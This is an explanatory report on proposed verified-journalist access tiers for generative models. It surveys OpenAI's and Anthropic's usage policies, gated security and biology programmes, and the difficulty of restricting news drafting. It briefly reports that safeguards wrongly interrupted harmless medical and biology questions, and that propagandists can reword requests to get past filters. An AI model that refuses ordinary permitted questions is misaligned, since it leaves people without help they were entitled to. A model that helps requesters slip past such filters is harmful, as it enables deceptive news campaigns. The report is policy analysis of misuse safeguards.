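# Verified-Journalist Access Tiers for Generative Models

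## What a verified-journalist tier is and what it is meant to prevent

A verified-journalist access tier is a proposed level of permission that would open a generative model's strongest news-writing abilities only to people or organisations that the developer accepts as doing journalism. Those users would have to make sure that a person reviews every draft before publication. A generative model is a program, trained on very large amounts of existing material, that produces new text, images or sound on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models.

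As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer a tier of this kind, so the example here has to be invented.

### A council vote, from request to record

Suppose a reporter at a small-town newspaper has attended a council meeting that ended in a 7–4 vote to sell a public car park. She has notes, an audio recording, the agenda papers and quotes from two councillors. She needs a 600-word story by six o'clock and asks a model to write it.

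Before the model writes anything, the developer has to confirm that the account belongs to a particular real person. A passport is enough for this identity check, but it doesn't show what the person does for a living. The developer therefore also asks for a credential, meaning evidence that a person or organisation does journalism, such as a press card, a letter from an editor, or a newspaper's membership of a press council. If the developer accepts the credential, it switches on the permission. This process would presumably happen once, or once a year, since a reporter on deadline cannot wait for it.

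The permission covers the model's ability to draft publishable news text. Transcribing the recording, translating it, searching the agenda papers and summarising a finished story are separate abilities that the tier would not restrict. The distinction is less clear in practice. Among the uses in OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI*, Politico's analysis of large volumes of public documents is plainly not drafting. The Associated Press also converts its articles into broadcast scripts, which is harder to classify because the output goes to an audience but the facts come from an existing story. Under the definition here, it probably counts as conversion rather than drafting. A resident who pastes in the council's minutes and asks for "a summary of last night's meeting" is an even harder case, because he gets something very like the reporter's story without mentioning news.

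A hallucinated detail is a specific statement, such as a quote, name, date or figure, that a model invented and presented as fact. For example, a model drafting a reporter's story about the sale of a car park might get the vote and the price right, but quote the leader of the opposition group calling the sale "a betrayal of the high street" when she never said it. The invented quote reads like the true sentences around it. Developers warn customers about the general problem. Anthropic's terms for schools, for instance, require customers to tell their users to check factual assertions independently, because they may be false, incomplete or out of date.

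Editorial review comes next. It is a check of the draft by someone who can change or reject it before publication. The editor compares the story with the notes and the recording, finds no source for the quote and cuts it. A colleague who may only fix the spelling is not doing editorial review in this sense. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a similar requirement for other fields, such as medical and legal advice, where a qualified person must "meaningfully review" what the model recommends, have authority to change it, and remain responsible for its accuracy.

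The newspaper then publishes the story and takes editorial responsibility for it, meaning it answers for the story legally and publicly. Finally, it keeps a record of who asked for the draft, what the model returned, who reviewed it and what that person changed. The developer depends on this record because review happens inside the newsroom, where the developer can't see it. Without the record, the developer has only the newspaper's word that anybody read the draft.

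### Two aims, and why one safeguard cannot serve both

The credential is meant to stop outsiders from mass-producing false news. Journalists could still publish a model's errors unintentionally, which the review is meant to prevent.

Mass production by outsiders is a documented problem. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's rules already prohibited this, but the prohibitions were scattered. In November 2026 the company gathered them into one section, which forbids, among other things, running fake media outlets to mislead people about where a message comes from and using seemingly independent sites to hide a common source.

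Those are rules about conduct. Anyone may draft news with Claude, and Anthropic's staff look for abuse and suspend the accounts they catch. A credential would work earlier, by keeping the operator of a fake news site from getting the drafts. That is the main argument for it, and it has some force because the campaigns happened despite a ban. But according to the same report, some of the offenders were state media outlets, which employ reporters and can issue them press cards. A check only on whether someone works for a news organisation would let them through.

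The case for the second aim rests on ordinary newsroom mistakes. Journalists and editors have missed invented quotes, which shows that professional status does not protect against hallucinated details. The model invents them as readily for journalists as for other users.

Verification and review cannot replace each other because they address different problems. The operator of a fabricated news site could meet a review requirement by reading each false story he ordered and approving it. And even if a developer verified every reporter in the country, their drafts could still contain made-up quotes.

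Either part can exist without the other, and each has. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) included a version of the review rule but required no credential. It listed "media or professional journalistic content" as a high-risk use, meaning systems that automatically generate content and publish it externally. Any customer could build such a system, but they had to disclose the use of AI and, for certain kinds of output, have a qualified professional in the field review the text before publication.

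The rule required review only for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. Anthropic "strongly encouraged" review for everything else. On a plain reading, a customer could have published an unreviewed automated report of a council's vote to sell a car park, because the report would neither advise anyone nor make a decision about an individual. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that journalism came off the high-risk list on 12 November 2026, so even this partial rule no longer applies to it. The list now has eleven areas, including legal advice and immigration status.

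Google has done the reverse, requiring a credential but setting no review rule. Its SynthID Detector is a portal for finding the hidden watermark that Google puts into AI-made images, audio and video. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* requires applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to apply from a corporate email address, which Google treats as confirmation of the job. Google leaves it to journalists to decide what they then publish. Even this simple credential can exclude freelancers. The form invites them to enter "freelance/independent" as their publisher but refuses personal email accounts, which may be the only kind they have.

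There is still a reason to combine the credential with the review condition. A promise to review drafts means little from an anonymous account, which can break it, lose access and sign up again under another name. The credential keeps outsiders out, but it also lets the developer hold a named newspaper to the promise, since the newspaper has something to lose by breaking it.

### Three versions of the proposal

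People could mean three rather different things by a tier for journalists, and they differ in what the public would lose.

1. In the strict version, the developer closes all news drafting to the public. The reporter can get her council story from the model, and the resident who writes a neighbourhood blog cannot.
2. In the bulk version, anyone can still ask for a council story. Only verified accounts can order stories by the hundred, or draft with reduced refusals, a setting under which the model declines fewer requests.
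3. In the extra-abilities version, drafting stays as open as it is now, and verified journalists get something on top: bigger quotas, perhaps, or early features, or reduced refusals that the public never had.

The strict version is the verified-journalist tier in the full sense, and the furthest from anything developers do. The nearest parallel in severity is from June 2026. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited its new GPT-5.6 to customers whom the US government had cleared. That episode shows that a developer can withhold a product from nearly everybody. But OpenAI restricted a whole model, which is technically simple because an account either has the model or does not. The strict version has to restrict one ability inside a model that everybody uses, so it needs a way to tell a news story from a newsletter,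 a school essay or a summary of last night's meeting. People will get round a loose test by rewording their requests, while a tight one will make the developer refuse even the council's own press officer.

The bulk version avoids most of this because it is based on quantity. Suppose a busy local reporter drafts five stories a day, while a network of fifty fake sites, each posting twenty stories a day, needs a thousand. A limit of thirty drafts a day for unverified accounts would not affect the reporter or the blogger, but the network would have to spread its work over at least 34 accounts. Anthropic already forbids coordinating malicious activity across multiple accounts, so the operator would be committing a second offence, perhaps a more visible one. The limit would not stop someone who needs only one well-timed false story.

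The version that grants extra abilities is the closest to existing practice. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for verified security professionals, unlocks more powerful capabilities at higher levels of verification, and that users in the top tier get a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Anthropic takes applications for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and its Life Sciences Verification Program. A journalistic equivalent might let a reporter who covers extremism get long quotations from a manifesto that the ordinary model declines to reproduce.

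It is also the version that does least for the first aim. If the public keeps ordinary drafting, the owner of a fake news site doesn't need verification, because the standard product already writes him a fluent council story. The tier could hinder mass producers only by reserving abilities they lack, and they already have access to fluent prose. This version also weakens the review condition, because a journalist who finds it tiresome can switch to a standard account and get much the same draft with no conditions. So the version that developers would find easiest to adopt would mostly serve journalists and only modestly encourage review.

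None of these versions of the tier covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or oversight. The tier would not affect fake reporters and propaganda sites that run their own models.

### What exists as of December 2026

Google's document research tool, Pinpoint, is the existing programme most like a journalist tier. It lets people search and transcribe large collections of files. According to Google's *Learn about Pinpoint*, any adult with a Google account can use it, including Gemini features that answer research questions with evidence from the user's documents. Google's *Pinpoint for Professionals* describes a higher level of access, for which journalists and academics submit a form with online proof of their role or work. Google may ask them further questions. Accepted applicants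 get 100 gigabytes of storage instead of one, 240,000 file uploads a day instead of 24,000, and roughly five times the usual quota for Gemini-powered features. They may also get some features early.

Google's credential check unlocks more use of a generative model, on top of a product that stays open to the public. It almost exactly fits the version of the tier that gives verified journalists extra abilities, except that the extra ability is research. Google does not require an editor to review anything, and people it turns down can still ask Gemini elsewhere to write an article.

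OpenAI does not require users to be journalists to write news with its models either. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid deceit, spam and impersonation by any user. They require human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in sensitive areas such as medicine, housing and migration, but do not name journalism among those areas. They also let OpenAI grant approved partners case-by-case exceptions to its restrictions, with written terms. A journalist tier would need roughly this mechanism, but ordinary news drafting currently needs no exception because it is not restricted.

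OpenAI supports newsrooms without restricting news drafting to verified journalists. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for graduate students and faculty at two American journalism schools. It also renewed a partnership that gives over 50 news organisations the chance of enterprise access and credits, and pointed to its support for a training programme that has served more than 165 newsrooms. OpenAI also runs a learning hub for journalists, editors and publishers. These programmes make the tools cheaper for journalists or teach them to use the tools better, but they do not amount to a verified-journalist tier, because a blogger who belongs to no scheme can still ask ChatGPT for the council story.

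## How AI developers have limited text generation since 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on about eight million web pages to continue any text a user typed, but declined to release the full version. The company published a list of misuses it was worried about, starting with misleading news articles.

GPT-2's best-known demonstration was a news story. OpenAI's staff typed two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 wrote the rest of the report, including quotes from a fictional biologist. The staff needed ten tries to get a version that good. Even so, anyone with the model could already produce plausible false news, and the model made up quotes without being asked. A verified-journalist tier would have to deal with both problems.

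### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model came out in November. The delay was meant to give researchers time to study misuse and work on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI also gave a few research institutions, including Cornell University, early access to the larger versions under legal agreements. A small trusted-user scheme therefore existed from the start, but it was for researchers studying the model rather than people using it to write.

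When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then the restriction was having less practical effect. In August two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replication of the full model. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version that was already public scored 6.72, so withholding the full model had kept very little from propagandists. This evidence doesn't show that the original fear was unfounded, because nine months is a short time in which to look for misuse, and GPT-2's stories tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs.

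In June 2020, OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 by keeping the model on its own servers and selling access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text and receive the model's continuation. A developer can cut off an API customer by closing the account, which would not work if the customer had downloaded the model.

OpenAI originally screened customers by requiring applicants to submit the purposes for which they wanted the model, according to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). A developer with such a system can withdraw access when the actual use strays too far from the stated one. This comes closer to an access tier than the GPT-2 release did, but OpenAI judged applicants by purpose rather than profession, so a reporter and the owner of a fake news site could both have applied with the purpose "drafting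 local news".

In 2022, OpenAI's publication policy for GPT-3 included an early form of the review condition. It allowed people to publish writing produced partly with the model, such as a book of short stories, if they put their own or their company's name to it and disclosed the role of AI where no reader could miss it. OpenAI offered a stock sentence in which the author declared that they had reviewed and edited the draft and took ultimate responsibility for it, which is close to what this report calls editorial responsibility. But OpenAI could not tell whether an author who printed the sentence had edited the draft at all.

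In November 2021 OpenAI ended this screening, replacing the GPT-3 waiting list with a faster, more automated sign-up that it said progress on its safeguards had made possible. A year later it released ChatGPT to anyone who opened an account. OpenAI had widened access to GPT-2 after looking for misuse and finding little, and to GPT-3 after coming to rely on other safeguards. In neither case had it shown that machine-written false news was a minor danger.

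### The case for trusted users

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues at OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory published an analysis of influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway an audience's opinions. They drew on a workshop with 30 experts. To run such an operation with a language model, a propagandist needs a suitable model to exist, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and readers whom the text affects. A developer that limits access tries to stop the propagandist before he has any text to distribute.

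Goldstein and colleagues describe one option as admitting only trusted institutions, such as known companies and research organisations, and keeping out individuals or governments likely to use the model for disinformation. The Chinese technology company Huawei seems to have initially planned something similar for its PanGu-α model. Another option is to cap the amount of text each user can generate, or to review users who send unusually many requests. Goldstein and colleagues expected a cap to limit the scale of an influence operation, but thought it might not prevent a more tailored one that needs only a few news articles.

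That contrast between large and small operations applies to caps. A list of trusted institutions would in principle stop both, because anyone not on it could not generate any articles. In practice, it would probably hinder large operations more. Someone who needs three false stories can write them by hand in an afternoon or pay somebody who has access, but someone who needs a thousand a day has no affordable substitute for the model. Admitting the wrong person would also do more harm under a list than under a cap, because a propagandist on the list could generate as much text as the real newspapers unless the developer also applied a cap.

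Approved customers can unintentionally give other people access to a model. Goldstein and colleagues note that customers often build applications, such as chatbots, through which their own users can type text into the model. They suggest that developers could forbid applications that pass on arbitrary text. In news, the problem would arise if a press agency got approval and then offered a drafting tool to two hundred client newspapers. The developer would have checked the agency but not the newspaper staff typing the requests.

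The same authors list three drawbacks that all such limits share:

- Effective restrictions are hard to run, especially if staff have to review applications and hear appeals.
- A company that wants to sell its model has a strong incentive not to put customers through a burdensome review.
- Propagandists can move to a model with weaker restrictions, so the limits work only if enough developers adopt them.

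Developers face a collective action problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers screened their customers, but each one gains by not doing so. OpenAI's 2021 decision fits that description, though the company gave a different reason for it. Goldstein and colleagues thought that strong industry norms, perhaps backed by regulation, could still make screening more common. They also argued that monitoring restricted models denies hostile actors some financial benefit, as long as the best of those models are well ahead of the best public ones.

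A propagandist drafting news needs only a model that can write a passable story, even if better models exist, and a test of GPT-3 suggests that models reached that point early. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked GPT-3 to write accurate and false tweets on eleven subjects that attract disinformation, such as vaccine safety and climate change. They also collected real tweets on the same subjects, then chose five tweets of each kind (true and false, human and machine) per subject, 220 in all. 697 people recruited online judged whether the tweets they saw were accurate and whether a person or a computer had written them.

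The respondents recognised 92% of the false tweets written by people as false, and 89% of those written by GPT-3. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. When they guessed whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet, their guesses were on average no better than random. Spitale and colleagues also cite an earlier test with articles of about 500 words, nearly the length of the council story, in which people correctly identified whether GPT-3 or a human was the writer 52% of the time.

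They concluded from this that until people have efficient ways to identify disinformation, it might be necessary to restrict such models, for instance by licensing them only to trusted users such as research institutions.

The experiment supports that proposal only weakly. GPT-3's larger advantage was in accurate tweets, which respondents recognised as accurate 84% of the time, against 72% for accurate tweets by people. A licence that excluded propagandists would also exclude a local clinic trying to explain a vaccine, unless the list of trusted users were very long. Tweets are also a poor stand-in for news reports because they lack the masthead, byline and quotes that make a report believable.

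Developers can rely only partly on the model itself to limit false text. When Spitale and colleagues asked GPT-3 for false tweets, it produced them in 80 of 102 cases, compared with 99 of 101 for accurate tweets. They attributed the failures to produce false tweets to the training material, which presumably contains a lot of text debunking claims such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism. There is no comparable body of text about a car park in a small town, so a model has nothing in its training to contradict a false report of how the council voted on it.

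The finding that machine text passes for human text is also the main problem for a trusted-user licence. If GPT-3 was already good enough to pass in 2022, every later downloadable model of similar quality weakens the licence a little more, however much better the restricted models are. This is a much bigger problem for news than for tasks such as finding software flaws, where a better model can do things that a worse one can't.

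### Anthropic's journalism clause

Anthropic took another approach. It did not screen writers but put conditions on some of the things they might do with the text.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), the earliest version in the company's policy history, had no rule for news. Businesses that used Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to disclose the use of AI and have a qualified professional review the content first. The policy also banned disinformation campaigns by any user.

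In June 2024 Anthropic extended the scheme to seven "high-risk" fields, including media and professional journalism. *Updating our usage policy* explained the category by saying that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise, and gave healthcare decisions and legal guidance as examples. That reasoning fits a diagnosis better than a report of a council vote, and the wording of the requirements reflects that mismatch.

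The clause applied only to software that published Claude's text automatically. It did not cover a reporter who asked Claude for a draft in a chat window and pasted it into the newspaper's own system. Arguably, it also did not cover a newspaper whose software waited for an editor to press a button before publishing. Even when no editor was involved, Anthropic required review only if the text advised people or decided something about them. An automated column telling readers which mortgage to take would probably have needed a professional's approval, but on a literal reading, an automated report accusing a named councillor of taking a bribe would not, though it could do the councillor far more harm.

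The rule also left unclear who counted as a qualified professional "in that field". For the mortgage column, that could mean a financial adviser, who knows whether the advice is sound, or an editor, who knows how to check a story. The disclosure rule required customers to tell people that they were using Anthropic's services to help inform their "decisions or recommendations", which describes the work of a bank or a clinic but not that of a newspaper reporting the previous night's events.

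Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the high-risk requirements from 15 September 2025, applying them only where the model's output was "consumer-facing" and not to dealings between businesses. Automatically published content was still on the high-risk list, and Rijo describes the 2025 version as requiring human review and disclosure of AI for it. If the policy kept the 2024 distinction between advice and everything else, the duty was narrower than this description suggests. The new limit also opened a gap in the news trade, because a press agency that sold automated match reports to newspapers could say that its customers were businesses, while a newspaper that ran the same reports on its own site was addressing consumers.

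Anthropic published the next version, which dropped the clause, on 8 October 2026, five weeks before it took effect. Southern (2026), in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, reported the removal the next day. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports that, according to Anthropic, the high-risk duties themselves do not change. That may well be right for the fields that remain, but a publisher with an automated news feed is no longer in one of them.

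The current policy describes high-risk uses as those that can affect an individual's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood, or access to housing, education or essential services. Journalism is no longer in this category, and the policy gives no reason why it used to be.

The new section on deceptive campaigns, meanwhile, is about who appears to be speaking. Besides fake outlets and networks that hide a common source, it forbids customers to conceal who has sponsored a message meant to influence public opinion, to build tools for deceptive campaigns, or to sell such campaigns as a service. A separate section on elections prohibits content that falsely appears to come from a real news outlet. Most of this was against the rules before, as Anthropic says itself. What changed is which rule a publisher is likely to run into. Three invented sites show the difference, on a plain reading of both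 texts:

| Site | Policy of June 2024 | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An openly automated site that reports council votes with no editor | High-risk; review encouraged, not required | Not on the high-risk list; no review rule |
| An automated column that recommends the same investment fund to all its readers | High-risk; professional review required | No review rule, because the finance category covers personalised recommendations |
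| A fake local newspaper with invented reporters, whose owner approves every story | Banned, under rules on fake personas and misleading people about origin | Banned, under a rule that names fake media outlets |

Anthropic has made its rules against outsiders mass-producing false news more explicit, but has withdrawn its only rule aimed at journalists publishing a model's errors. These are the two problems a journalist tier is meant to address.

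An error might still break the policy in another way. Anthropic forbids customers to create or disseminate "deceptive or misleading information" about a person, and an invented quote from the leader of the opposition group is certainly misleading. The section's heading refers to disinformation, which normally implies intent, but the sentence itself does not mention intent. Anthropic could therefore act against a careless newspaper, but only after publication, and the newspaper would have had no instruction to check the draft first.

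Elsewhere, the policy still makes an exception for journalism. Anthropic bans the use of Claude to track people without their consent but exempts journalism, provided nobody uses the work for the prohibited purposes. A reporter may therefore use Claude to work out from flight records where a minister has been. Anthropic doesn't define journalism there or ask for a press card. Because the exception covers an activity, Anthropic doesn't have to decide who is a journalist, but it must judge doubtful cases on evidence from the account.

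### What a usage policy can enforce

A usage policy is part of a contract. It binds the customer and gives the developer grounds to close an account, but it gives a misled reader no obvious legal claim. The developer may not know who the customer is without a credential, or what the customer does with the text without an audit. The policy still has some effect, mainly in two areas.

The journalism clause, though weak, could have influenced how honest customers behaved. Cornelißen warns companies that build on Claude that a client, or their own legal department, can now hold the policy's explicit wording against them. The journalism clause would have allowed the same. An editor who wanted to keep a checking step in an automated system could show managers that the supplier strongly encouraged one. She has not been able to use that argument since November 2026. It is unknown how many newsrooms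 used the clause this way, and the number may be close to zero.

Developers can also act sooner. The 2025 text let Anthropic throttle, suspend or end access if it learned of a violation. Now Anthropic can act if it only suspects one, and it can also begin with a warning or a limit. Rijo noticed the change and thought it mattered to every customer. It probably does matter for fake news sites, because a developer's staff can see that one account has ordered the same story under forty mastheads but usually can't prove who owns the forty sites.

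Suspicion also harms real publishers. A regional newspaper group with forty local titles also runs one story under forty mastheads, and its account activity alone may look much like the fake network's. The difference is whether the group hides its ownership, which shows on the websites rather than in the requests. A credential would help the honest publisher more than it would hinder the dishonest one, because a developer that already knows the group could leave it alone.

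A rule requiring editorial review is harder to enforce than a rule against deception. Developers can find signs of fake personas and bulk orders in the requests, but they can't tell from the requests whether an editor read a draft, so they have to ask.

An archived version of Anthropic's customer terms requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. It also lets customers decide where human review is appropriate. Under these terms, Anthropic could find out how a newspaper uses the service, but would have little basis to object if the newspaper decided that council reports don't need an editor.

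Suppose a developer did require review and used such a right to run a small audit. A newspaper publishes 600 machine-drafted stories a month, and the developer asks for the review records of 20, chosen at random. If the newspaper skips review on one story in ten, the chance that the audit includes at least one unreviewed story is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it skips one in fifty, the chance falls to about a third. An audit of this size would thus expose a newsroom that had stopped reviewing stories, but would usually miss one that skipped review only rarely.

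Even that assumes the records are truthful. An editor can click "approve" on forty drafts in ten minutes without reading any of them, and each click creates a record of review. To suspect this, the developer would have to look at the approval times or at how much the drafts changed.

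## OpenAI's Daybreak, a working tier for verified security professionals

OpenAI runs an access tier for people who protect computer systems. It launched in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. An access tier doesn't depend on catching users after they break the rules, as a usage policy mostly does.

OpenAI built the tier because the same abilities help defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an intruder could use, in their code. The user might want to fix the flaws or break in through them, and the request would read the same either way. Restrictions meant for attackers had therefore hindered honest security work, so OpenAI decided to judge such requests partly by who was making them.

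By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). In August it introduced the current levels, Blue and Red.

### What each level unlocks

OpenAI's systems screen security requests and may block one before the model answers. The model may also decline a request because OpenAI trained it to. Blue relaxes the screening, and Red adds specialised models that OpenAI trained to decline less often.

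An account with neither has Standard access, which is enough for everyday work such as reviewing and patching code. Blue is for jobs like analysing malicious software or responding to a break-in. Red is for authorised assessments, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weak points, and for research into new vulnerabilities. In late November 2026 OpenAI matched the levels to its main models as follows:

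| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Usual safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
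| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue user who picks one of the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra, gets the same refusals as anyone else.

The levels differ most on the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. The test, which OpenAI wrote itself, shows that the company can identify a class of requests and withhold help with them from nearly everyone, but not how often a standard account has an innocent request refused.

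### Applying

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. In a company, any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. Governments have their own form.

Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves at sign-in that the account's owner is present, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because OpenAI wants a credential that nobody can copy off the device. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organisations go through a separate process.

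Approval is never automatic, and signing a contract doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. That last criterion is far more subjective than a passport check, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's April promise to use "clear, objective criteria" and avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. Applicants who fail verification can't get an explanation, because OpenAI's support staff don't override the decision or describe the checks behind it.

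### From approval to a request

Suppose a hospital gets Red approval so its security team can test the online booking system. Access is off by default, so an administrator turns it on for only the team's four analysts. If the hospital's own software calls the models directly, the administrator turns access on for one named project, which can't be the default project that everything else uses.

An analyst still has to turn Daybreak on before she sends a request; otherwise, the usual safeguards apply. Even with every setting turned on, OpenAI may block a request that looks too dangerous or ambiguous.

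The hospital may test only systems it owns or has explicit permission to test. It may not resell the access or build it into anything that outsiders use. The security news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would also closely monitor and supervise organisations with Red.

OpenAI exempts approved security companies, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, from the ban on outside use so that they can use the models in work for their customers. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), these partners don't share their access to the models with customers, and they review the findings before anyone acts on them.

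OpenAI can also withdraw approval. An individual who removes the last qualifying key from their account can lose approval, and adding a key again doesn't restore it. They have to repeat the identity check and reapply, and they may not be approved again.

OpenAI found and corrected a technical fault in its verification process, then removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and emailed the users to ask them to verify again under its current rules, which might be stricter than the ones they had originally met. OpenAI did not say when this happened, what had gone wrong or how many accounts were involved. The fault had presumably let some accounts through without a proper check, but the honest professionals among them lost access too. A newspaper that relied on a drafting tool every evening would struggle if it lost access this way on election night.

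### Other gated releases in 2026

Anthropic has a similar scheme for security work, the *Cyber Verification Program*, with three levels called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access and may have to photograph themselves and show a passport or other official document. An organisation can have up to 75 users with Red Team Access and up to 25 with Specialized Access, which covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

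Its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic passes requests about life-science research and development to an Opus model. Vetted biologists can send the same requests to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August that the first participants had enrolled. The newest version is also open only to vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

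Anthropic has closed off one subject in a publicly available model. This is evidence that the basic engineering is possible for the strict version of a journalist tier, which would close news drafting to the public.

Anthropic lets media organisations apply for one restricted tool, which detects the invisible watermark in text written by its newer models. The tool has been in private preview since September, and fact-checkers are also among those who can apply. Like Google's SynthID Detector, it helps journalists check other people's material and does not restrict drafting.

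For the restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, by contrast, OpenAI sent the US government the names of customers, and the government responded with feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan describe. Critics objected that companies had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default, and by August it was offering Sol more widely with safeguards. The same arrangement would be much worse for news, because it would give a government a say in which newspapers got the best tools.

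### What would work in a newsroom

Much of Daybreak would need little change for journalists. A newspaper could hold one approved account, and its administrator could give the permission to reporters and editors but not to the advertising department, which would be a useful restriction at a paper that also produces sponsored articles. Hardware keys would help against a propagandist who steals a reporter's login, but they only confirm that the right person is signing in, so other evidence would be needed to show that the person is a journalist.

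The per-request switch is less promising for journalists. A security analyst turns Daybreak on because the model otherwise declines her requests. A reporter who can already get a council story from a standard account has no such reason, particularly if the switch brings a duty of review. It would work only in a tier that withheld something reporters wanted until they turned it on.

The ban on customer-facing use concerns who may use the model, so it need not stop newspapers from publishing work made with it, because a reader of a finished article isn't using the model. Anthropic makes this distinction explicit for security firms. With extra approval, a firm's staff may use Claude for a client if the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, never prompts the model and never sees its raw output. The firm must also name a company officer who signs off on the service.

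This is the nearest thing to a review condition in any of these programmes, and it would be close to editorial review if the clients were readers. It would also stop an approved press agency from passing a drafting tool on to its client newspapers, because Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model.

Some of Anthropic's grounds for refusal would be useful too. In an October 2026 edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. A developer could apply the same tests to a state broadcaster whose government can tell it what to publish.

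The technical means of revoking access would also work for journalists, but a developer would have less evidence on which to base the decision. OpenAI can automatically check whether an account has a hardware key, but no account setting shows whether an editor has read a draft. Newspapers also report on OpenAI and Anthropic. If a developer cut off a critical newspaper and the developer's support staff could not explain why, many readers would suspect retaliation, and the newspaper could not easily prove or disprove it. A developer also should not borrow OpenAI's criterion about strengthening the field, because it would then be grading some of its own critics on their contribution to journalism.

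### Whose permission a story needs

The deepest difference is what the user has permission to do. An in-house team that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. The hospital owns its booking system and can therefore agree to have it attacked. Its agreement matters because the hospital would suffer most directly if the attack went wrong.

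A news story has no such owner. The council doesn't own the fact that it voted 7–4 to sell the car park, and the opposition leader has no right to approve the report. A developer that required her consent would give the people in the news a veto over it. An editor can authorise publication, but only on behalf of the newspaper, not the people an error would hurt.

Developers of security tools mostly take the customer's word that a test is authorised, so the check is weaker than it sounds. But if a test looks suspicious, someone can ask the system's owner whether they agreed to it. The corresponding question for a suspicious news story is whether it is true, which a signed authorisation can't settle.

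### The separability argument

A critic of the strict version can go further and argue that news drafting is the wrong kind of thing to put behind a gate. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A gate needs a restricted request that the developer can recognise.
2. A true news story and a false one can have the same form.
3. Therefore a filter that looks for news stories must either block ordinary writing or miss deception.

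The need for a recognisable request is hard to dispute, and the gap between 1.5% and 95.0% suggests that Daybreak has one. But filters still make many mistakes on recognisable subjects. Anthropic reported in September that its latest biology safeguards interrupted harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than those launched with Fable 5, so the original safeguards had evidently been stopping many people who only wanted to know about an illness.

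The claim about form is strongest for local and recent events. In the running example, "the council voted 7–4 to sell the car park" is true and "the council voted 7–4 to close the library" is false. Both stories would have a headline, a vote, a price or a saving, and two quotes. The model has no independent knowledge of the meeting, so it can't tell which story is false. A careless propagandist may reveal his intent by asking for a "fake" story, but he can learn to leave the word out.

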